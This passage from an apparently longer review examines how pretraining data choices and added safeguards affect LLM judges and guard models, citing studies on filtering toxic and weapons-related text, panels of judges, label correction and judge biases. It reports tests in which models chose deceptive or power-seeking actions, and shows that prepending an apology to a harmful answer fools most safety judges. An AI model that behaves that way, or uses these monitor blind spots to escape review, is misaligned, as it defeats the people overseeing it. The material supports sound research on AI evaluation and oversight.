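They then tested the idea on real text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%. For each of the model's attention heads (small units that pass information between words), they trained a simple classifier to tell toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. With 25% 4chan, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average than with none, and more of them were very accurate. That model had also trained on more text overall, which may explain part of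 the gain.

Next, the researchers steered 30 of the most accurate heads away from toxicity while the model wrote, much as Xu and colleagues steered judges. The table compares a model trained only on C4 with one whose corpus was 10% 4chan. The two toxicity columns give Perspective's ratings of the output, from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. The last column shows how badly each model predicted ordinary web text, so lower is better.

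| Corpus | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 and 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 and 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 and 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 and 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. When both were steered equally strongly, it was less toxic on both sets of prompts. But strong steering harmed its general ability more than the clean model's, raising its perplexity from about 14 to 25, so it is fairer to compare models with similar prediction loss, such as the 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against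 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

The benefit also depends on the post-training method. Adding 10% 4chan text to the pre-training data lowered ToxiGen toxicity only from 39.3 to 37.6 when post-training used example dialogues, but from 38.9 to 27.5 when it used preferences.

Li and colleagues tested the models as judges only briefly. They gave each pre-trained model four worked examples, asked it whether ToxiGen statements were toxic, and compared its answers with human ratings. The models detected toxicity better as the share of 4chan text in pre-training rose to 25%, whereas steering worked best at about 10%. The ideal amount of toxic text may therefore be higher for a model that judges text than for one that writes it.

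The researchers did not test the steered models as judges. The same shift away from toxicity might make these models judge toxic text to be harmless. A developer who uses one steered model both to write and to judge text would need to check for this.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

The evidence for removal is stronger when the target is specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used the filter described in the previous section to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did no better than chance on this subject when the researchers scored each possible answer separately, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much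 as models that relied on safeguards added in post-training.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one with and one without the text that a small classifier had flagged. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the part of the score that reflects knowledge fell by

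(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The models did not get significantly worse at general knowledge, science, prose or code. But even the unfiltered model had learned little about weapons, and 2.9 points is a small difference on which to base a conclusion about much larger models.

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, such as the rest of a news story about farming that contains one sentence on infections. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to keep closely related biology. A classifier marked medical passages, such as the words "insert the catheter". In one version, they excluded the marked tokens from what the model learned to predict. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

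They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computing when they had replaced tokens, and 1/30 when they had removed whole documents. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly lower than the unfiltered model on biology, but no worse on other subjects. Asked about bone cysts, one filtered model described them as "a type of bacteria". Running the classifier used only a small part of the total computing.

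All three experiments measured what models know. None asked a filtered model to decide whether someone else's answer was dangerous.

### What a judge could recognise without the removed text

Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of their filtered models to separate medical from non-medical words. These did only slightly worse than classifiers trained on an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They had much more trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could apparently recognise that a text was medical, but not distinguish one area of medicine from another.

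A second test is closer to the work of a guard model. The researchers trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then gave them new questions of both kinds. The model with replaced tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing more of the ordinary ones. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

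Rathi and Radford suggest that a model learns to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. This would explain why a model trained without medical text can still detect it, while a model trained without toxic text is worse at detecting toxicity. The name of a rare drug is unfamiliar to the model in any context, but a hateful sentence can consist entirely of common words, which are familiar even to a model that has never seen them used that way.

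A guard that only has to block a whole subject may therefore work with little knowledge of it. A judge of medical answers needs more knowledge, because a safe dose and a lethal one can appear in otherwise identical sentences. Neither test covered that distinction, but a model that confuses cysts with bacteria is unlikely to tell the two doses apart reliably.

Giving a filtered model the missing facts when it judges could help. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. This helps a developer who wants the model to check claims against a reference, but it makes filtering less useful for keeping the knowledge from users. However, the answers were easy to find in the summaries. A judge might have to infer that a harmless-looking procedure is dangerous, and that may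 not be written in the reference.

O'Brien and colleagues also speculate about why the results for toxicity and biology differ. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model can acquire tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests from many kinds of text, because these don't depend on precise knowledge. This explanation concerns what a model produces, whereas judging text may depend on both factual knowledge and learned tendencies. Facts help determine whether advice on vaccines is harmful, but they matter little in deciding whether a joke is demeaning.

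### Adding examples of good conduct

A developer can also keep the harmful text and add examples of better behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* compares this with removal for text about AI. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI behaved well in one set, and in the other it deceived people, sought power or did other things its developers would not want.

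The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. They had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these situations and kept the rest for a separate test. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, the one that went against their developers' intentions:

| Pre-training text | Matching situations | Other situations |
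|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. The drop from 40% to 6% in situations without matching documents suggests that the model learned something general. The drop from 45% to 9% in the matching situations might reflect little more than repetition, because each had about 2,800 documents on the same theme.

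The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 51% may mean only that the model had no preference. The bad examples made no difference in the other situations, and after post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. The good examples still helped after post-training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Training on the good examples also lowered average performance on seven general tests by two to four points.

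Developers may not need to add such text from the start. In one study, adding it only in the last tenth of pre-training gave most of the benefit. However, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports an advantage from introducing safety-related text within the first fifth of training. The two studies used different texts and tests, so the best time may depend on the purpose.

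These results concern the model's own choices, and it is unclear how they would carry over to a judge that monitors other AI systems. The stories often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, which might teach a judge what such temptations look like. They might also teach it to expect AI systems to behave well, and so to overlook one that doesn't. A judge trained without any discussion of AI might be neutral, but might fail to recognise sabotage. The researchers have released all four models, so others could test these possibilities by giving each model the same records of good and bad conduct and comparing their recall and false alarms.

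### The options for a judge

Developers can combine these approaches, but few of them have any evidence from tests of judging:

| Option | Tested on judging? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove toxic text | Yes | Models identified toxic text less well (Longpre and colleagues) |
| Remove a field of knowledge | Partly | Models recognised the field but struggled to separate its parts (Rathi and Radford) |
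| Keep or add toxic text | Yes | Detection improved (Li and colleagues; Caselli and colleagues) |
| Keep harmful text and label it | No | Models wrote less toxic text on one of two tests (Li and colleagues) |
| Add counterexamples | No | A model made better choices itself (*Alignment Pretraining*) |
| Train separate models to answer and to judge | Partly | Specialised detectors worked well, but nobody tested a full pair |

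Labelling looks attractive for a judge because it pairs harmful text with a verdict. In one version, Li and colleagues put a sentence before each training text stating whether it was toxic, and later prompted the model to continue a "non-toxic post". Its toxicity on ToxiGen was 19.0, compared with 41.4 for the model trained on C4 without labels, but the two models scored about the same on RealToxicityPrompts (30.1 against 31.2).

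Labelling is risky because a classifier has to supply the labels. If the classifier misses hateful posts about women, an ordinary filter leaves them in the corpus. A labelling system would also mark them as harmless, and a judge trained on the result would learn to treat such posts as harmless. Labelling therefore needs more accurate classifiers than filtering does, or at least an option to leave uncertain documents unlabelled.

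Counterexamples avoid some of this problem, since a developer can write them for a known fault. For a health myth, they could be pages that quote the myth and explain the error, so that the judge learns why to reject it. They would also suit faults like a slanted account of a government, where ordinary web text may contain too little criticism. But added text can have unexpected effects. O'Brien and colleagues added false documents about dangerous biology, hoping to confuse a model that might later be taught the subject. The documents gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

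Training separate models avoids a compromise. The model that talks to users can learn from filtered text, while the judge learns from text that includes what it has to detect. The filters in the removal experiments already work this way. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on the subject they kept from the main model.

Such a detector can be small. To find medical words, Rathi and Radford first used ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.812 on their test set. A pair of models that they pre-trained on educational web pages, with 122 million parameters in total, scored 0.880. Most of this gain came from the design of the models and the general choice of text. Taking half of the pre-training text from medical papers made no clear difference, with a score of 0.877.

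Chen and colleagues tried a more direct use of harmful text. They trained a "canary" model on documents about weapons and compared its predictions with those of the original model:

score(*x*) = log *P*_canary(*x*) − log *P*_original(*x*)

A document with a high score is much more predictable to the canary than to the original model, so it probably resembles the harmful documents. If the canary has a perplexity of 8 on a page and the original has 12 (invented numbers), the score per token is log(12/8) = 0.41. In tests on synthetic documents, the canary did worse than a small classifier trained on labelled examples (F1 of 0.94) and than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions (0.96).

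The same experiment gives a reason to distrust such scores. When Chen and colleagues required Claude to confirm the small classifier's flags before removing a document, the filtering no longer reduced the new model's knowledge of weapons and seemed to increase it slightly. The best judge on the synthetic test did not improve filtering on the real corpus, perhaps because real web pages differ from documents a language model writes on request.

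Pre-training two large models from scratch would be expensive. A developer could instead train one on filtered text and then continue training a copy on the removed documents, much as Caselli and colleagues did with BERT. Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, and concluded that a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently. If the removed documents were about weapons, the developer would have to keep the copy from users.

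A separate judge that learns to recognise prejudice from prejudiced text might still inherit those prejudices. The tests of toxic text in this section measured overall detection, and in the RoBERTa experiment the overall score stayed nearly constant while the groups the classifier protected changed. A judge trained on 4chan could catch more hate overall but become more lenient towards hate against the groups the forum attacks most. Testing this would require giving the same hateful sentences about different groups to judges that differ only in how much of this text they were trained on.

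## Panels, human labels and outside evidence

Most people who use a judge cannot choose its base model's training data. They can still add other judges, compare its verdicts with human labels, give it evidence, rewrite its instructions or train it further. How much each step helps depends largely on whether it adds information the judge lacks.

### Why more judges should help

The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. He showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as more voters join, provided that each voter is right more often than not and that they err independently. If three judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

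0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With nine such judges, the majority is right 98% of the time.

Judges that share errors gain less from voting. Suppose that *k* judges have the same error rate, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of φ. If σ² is the variance of one judge's errors, the variance of their average is

(σ² / *k*) · (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average of *n* independent judges would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

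*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Nine judges therefore count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1.

### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies this formula to a panel from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of 1,000 test items consisted of two sentences, and the judges had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled every item, and their most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so

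*n* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

More judges of the same kind would add little, because *n* can never exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the panel reached about 94%. On two similar sets of items, the panel did worse than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%).

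The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, since you need labels to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% accuracy, so a developer who picked one at random would on average have done 4.5 points worse than the panel. A panel can therefore protect against a bad choice of judge even when it doesn't beat the best one.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. Weighting the votes differently could not have corrected these items, because no judge chose the right label. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label. The judges were unanimous on 319 items in total, so their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

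Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the test deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

Choosing judges from different companies did not stop them from making similar errors. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel of nine judges was worth. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

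### A panel that beat its members

A larger panel did better in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon, 2026), where models checked facts about products, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. Seven models with three prompts each made up a panel of 21 judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Its majority vote was still 95.2% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

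However, the answers counted as correct partly depended on the panel. Each item came with a label from the program that generated it. If the panel agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of items, the researchers accepted the label without review. An expert decided the rest. The study could therefore record panel errors only on the items the expert reviewed.

In an audit of 400 accepted labels, the expert would have changed 12. Scarinci and colleagues estimate from this audit that 2.37% of the accepted labels are wrong, or about 2.1% of the whole set. Counting these as errors lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The single judges' scores would change too, and a judge that disagreed with the panel on those items might score higher. The panel may still be better than its best member, but its three-point lead is uncertain.

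The two panels were worth a similar number of votes, so that number alone does not predict whether a panel will beat its best judge. The kind of task probably matters too, because people can usually tell from a product description whether a stand is silver, but they often disagree about what a sentence implies.

Using different models improved accuracy more than using different prompts. Three models with one prompt each had an average accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Errors were also more correlated between judges built on the same model (0.53) than between judges built on different models (0.34).

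### Panels that judge safety

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether panels resist superficial cues in safety judgements. Eleven judges from five model families judged which of two answers was safer, for prompts about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, the researchers put an apology in front of a harmful answer and left the rest unchanged. For a request for tweets about "chemtrails", the altered answer contained an apology, a statement that the chatbot could not respond, and then the tweets.

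When the judges compared an answer with its apologetic copy, the right verdict was a tie, but nine of the eleven favoured the apology. GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest preference: the apologetic copy won 97 percentage points more often than it lost. The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to one model's answers changed that model's win rate by up to 15 points, while changing the order of the answers had an effect of up to 29 points.

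The researchers formed one panel from the larger model in each family and another from the smaller models. For a third, they picked three judges that agreed well with people or resisted the cues, including two with opposite preferences for the order of the answers. This third panel was the most robust, though they had chosen its members using the same tests, and it was still sensitive to apologies and to order. Two of its members favoured apologies and the third was close to neutral, so there was no opposite bias to cancel theirs in the vote.

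The preference for apologies probably comes from post-training, in which chatbots learn to apologise when they refuse a request. A panel can't remove a bias that most of its members share, wherever the bias comes from. It helps most when its members differ in the bias at issue, as the four RoBERTa models trained on partisan text did.

### Correcting a measured rate

Human labels can reveal an error that every model shares. Developers often label only a small sample by hand and let a judge assess the rest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to combine the human labels with the judge's assessments. The simplest is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978.

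The correction uses the judge's true positive rate (TPR), which is its recall, and its false positive rate (FPR), which is its false-alarm rate. If θ is the true share of harmful answers, the judge will flag this share of all answers:

*m* = θ · TPR + (1 − θ) · FPR

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*m* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose that people label 200 harmful and 800 harmless answers (invented numbers). The judge flags 160 of the harmful ones, so its TPR is 0.80, and 40 of the harmless ones, so its FPR is 0.05. It then flags 12% of 100,000 new answers. The corrected share of harmful answers is

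(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.093

The judge's own figure of 12% was too high because the judge flagged many harmless answers, even though it missed a fifth of the harmful ones.

The corrected figure is imprecise because the false positive rate is itself an estimate. Finding 40 false alarms in 800 answers is consistent with a true rate of 3.5% or 6.5%, which would make the corrected share 11.1% or 7.5% respectively. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a range that includes the uncertainty from both the labelled sample and the larger set. Shen and colleagues instead restrict the two error rates to values that fit the labelled sample. In their tests, a version that also groups answers by the judge's confidence had a mean squared error up to roughly 30% below that of the best competing method, with the largest gains when there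 were few labels.

The correction can still fail when the mix of harms changes. Suppose the judge catches 90% of slurs but only 20% of health myths, and six in seven harmful answers in the labelled sample contain slurs. Its average TPR is then 80%, as above. If a new model produces slurs and myths in equal numbers, the TPR falls to 55%. If 9.3% of answers are still harmful, the judge would flag 9.7% of all answers, and the old correction would give an estimate of 6.2%. Labelling enough examples of each kind of harm would avoid the mistake, but only for kinds that someone thought to include.

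Even a perfect correction changes only the overall rate. It doesn't identify which answers the judge missed, so it can improve a safety report without improving a guard model or a corpus filter.

One study compares voting among judges with correcting each judge's bias. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged other models' feedback on faulty computer programs. They recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote among such lenient judges will also be lenient. The researchers then used human labels for feedback from five models to estimate and correct that bias. The labels took about 200 hours of work. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports a largest remaining error of 1.2%, half that of the best voting method.

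### How many labels a judge can save

A good judge reduces the number of human labels needed for a precise estimate. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no debiasing method can save more than half of the labels. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge, however many verdicts it gave.

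A simple case shows how such a limit can arise. One common method starts from the judge's average verdict on a large set and adjusts it using the labelled sample. With unlimited verdicts, this method can save a share of the labels equal to ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Suppose that a model fails on a share ε of its answers and that the judge is wrong equally often. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are false alarms, since it then flags every failure along with an equal number of sound answers. In that case,

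ρ² = (1 − 2ε) / (2(1 − ε))

If ε is 0.1, the saving is 44%. It approaches 50% as ε gets smaller but never reaches it.

Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments than the theoretical limit allows. The limit matters most for the newest models, because a more capable judge may not exist for them.

### When the labels are biased too

People also share errors. The study of nine judges estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same three sets of items. By the formula above, their errors had an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, much lower than the 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. But the study treated whatever answer most people chose as correct, so a mistake made by most people would not have counted as an error.

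Correcting a judge with biased labels will move it towards the bias. If the people who label a sample mark down answers in African American Language, a judge that does the same will seem accurate and a fair judge will seem too generous. More labels from the same people would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Recruiting people who speak the dialect or, for medical claims, people with medical training would help more.

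It can also be unclear whether a judge's preference is a bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for text length. In one set of summaries, longer ones tended to have higher human quality scores (a correlation of 0.79), and the correction made it harder to identify the best ones. The correction helped on another set, where the human labels did not favour length. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether the people who rated the summaries valued the extra information or were themselves too impressed by length.

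### Showing the judge the source

A judge cannot detect some faults from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it detected that one gave a price per square foot.

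Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On a set of answers in which people had marked the errors, the most capable judge had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source passages, while a mid-tier judge given the passages scored 0.336. On a second set, the three judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, not far above guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

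Giving the judges only the most relevant 11% of the source text preserved 98% of the recall. But when a correct summary of a news article was added beside the article itself, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. The judge may have treated acceptable differences from that summary as errors.

A judge without the relevant material can also make another system worse. In one test, a model revised its answers in response to a judge that was not given the user's instructions, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers simply told the model to revise its answers, the share rose to 87%. A judge that was given the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the share nearly as much as the first judge. The researchers work for a company, Hosho, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they recorded and tested met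 the targets they had set. The large effect of giving a judge the source does not depend on those predictions.

These blind spots come from the set-up rather than from pre-training, so replacing the judge's base model would not give it the missing passages. A source can also help with an inherited false belief by contradicting a myth that the judge learned from the web, but only if the source is independent of the text from which the judge learned it. A judge that looks up a health myth on the web may find more pages that repeat it.

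The judge must also use the evidence it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges short explanations of potentially unfamiliar terms in user requests. For slang and events from after July 2024, the explanations raised the F1 score by an average of 0.06. For regional terms in four other languages, they did not consistently help, probably because the judges could already interpret many of those terms. The explanations were more likely to change a verdict if the words in the request were rare in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart.

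This suggests that evidence influences a judge less on subjects the judge already learned about in pre-training. But the explanations in this experiment did not contradict what the judges believed, so it remains unclear how often a source would correct a judge that believes a myth.

### Problems that a judge notices but cannot report

A judge may detect a fault that its instructions give it no way to record. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Reviewers read the full conversations and compared their findings with the output of the system's built-in checks. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, and the checks had caught two of them (22%). In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the checks had flagged none.

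The judge's rubric had three categories: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, whether it kept to the brand's voice, and whether it personalised the service. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found across all batches did not fit any of these. Those that didn't fit included losing track of the customer's cart and mishandling a request to confirm an order.

The judge often detected such problems anyway. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about carts or confirmations, and 113 of them appeared under "brand voice". Zhang and colleagues describe a case, also placed under "brand voice", in which a customer mentioned a dairy allergy but still confirmed the order.

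The notes had no effect because the software that decided whether a conversation had failed did not use the judge's scores. It counted a conversation as failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Statistical correction could not have helped either, because if a check never flags anything, its TPR and FPR are both zero and the formula for θ becomes 0/0.

This is one company's account of its own system, and the two-out-of-nine result comes from a small sample (95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). But the cause is clear enough to suggest a fix. Adding the missing categories and connecting the scores to the decision would let the system act on problems the judge already detects. Someone first had to read the conversations to find out which categories were missing.

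### Judges that resist a new policy

If a judge's standard is wrong, the simplest remedy is to write a better one into the prompt. Alloula and colleagues tested whether judges follow a written policy that differs from what they have learned. Under one policy, every mention of self-harm counted as safe and every mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive subject counted as unsafe, even in a neutral question about where to find help.

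To follow these policies, the judges would have had to change more than 15% of their verdicts on a set of prompts in four languages, but they changed about 5% on average. They performed about as well with the researchers' ordinary policy as with no policy. A developer who tested only the ordinary policy might conclude that the judges were following it, when they may have been applying their own standard.

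The researchers then removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the same prompts into class 1 and class 2, with the same definitions. The judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often, though still less often than they should have. Misunderstanding the new definitions therefore cannot explain most of their resistance. Neutral labels take no extra effort and may be worth trying whenever a policy departs from common practice.

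Alloula and colleagues attribute the resistance to safety training, which is part of post-training. They did not test models that had only been pre-trained, so some of the resistance could come from pre-training.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges more responsive to a change of policy. They had four small models judge records of AI agents at work, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all in the expected direction. The two results are compatible because Weng and colleagues asked the judges to be more or less strict about the same risks, while Alloula and colleagues changed which subjects counted as unsafe. Weng and colleagues also included many borderline cases, where a verdict changes more easily.

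Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning also altered up to 9.1% more of the judges' verdicts than running the same prompt again. For three of the four judges, moving the exceptions to the start of the policy was the most disruptive change. A developer who rewrites a policy to correct a bias should therefore also test a rewrite that keeps the original meaning, to see how much of the effect comes from the wording.

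### Training a judge to ignore a cue

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the judge's weights instead of its prompt. They covered 12 biases, including preferences for long answers, confident language and citations, and reactions to signs of a person's gender or race. To measure a bias, they took pairs of answers that people had ranked and added a misleading cue, such as "Undoubtedly" at the start of a wrong answer. A strong model then checked that the better answer was still better.

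To create training data, Zhou and colleagues generated worse answers containing cues that can bias a judge, so the judge had to ignore the cues to choose correctly. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to train judges that write out a verdict. For judges that return only a score, they used contrastive learning, which teaches a model to separate good examples from bad ones. They report that this training reduced the biases and largely preserved the judges' general ability.

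The method suits cues that are already known and irrelevant to quality. An automated search for biases could help find more such cues. But Zhou and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge, so their training would not correct a judge that rates a health myth as true. The method also depends on the original human rankings. If people preferred longer answers for good reasons, training a judge to ignore length could make it worse, as the correction for length did with the summaries.

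### Choosing between the remedies

The remedies reach different blind spots, and the cheapest ones tend to add the least independent information:

| Remedy | Blind spots it can reach | Main cost | Independent information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of models | Faults that most members catch | Several verdicts for each item | Little, if the models share errors |
| Human-labelled sample | Faults that the labellers recognise, but mainly as a rate | Many hours of skilled work | A lot, except where people share the judge's bias |
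| Source documents | Claims that the source contradicts | Finding a reliable source for each item | A lot, if the source is independent of the training text |
| Better rubric | Faults that the judge notices but cannot report | Human review to find missing categories | The reviewers' findings |
| New policy in the prompt | Standards that the judge does not hold strongly | Very low | Only the developer's standard |
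| Debiasing training | Irrelevant cues that someone has named | Paired examples and access to the weights | Only what the examples contain |

Cost can rule out a panel for large jobs. The 21 judges in the Amazon study cost about two cents per product, which is cheap for 12,726 products but would come to $20 million for a billion web pages. Running such a panel on every document in a corpus is too expensive, but a developer could use one to label training examples for a small filter, though the filter might learn the errors that the judges share.

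When people review the items on which a panel's judges disagree, they also need to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts to find errors that all the judges share. In the study of nine judges, the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, which contained about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 errors, where all nine judges chose the same wrong label, are the most likely to reflect a shared blind spot.
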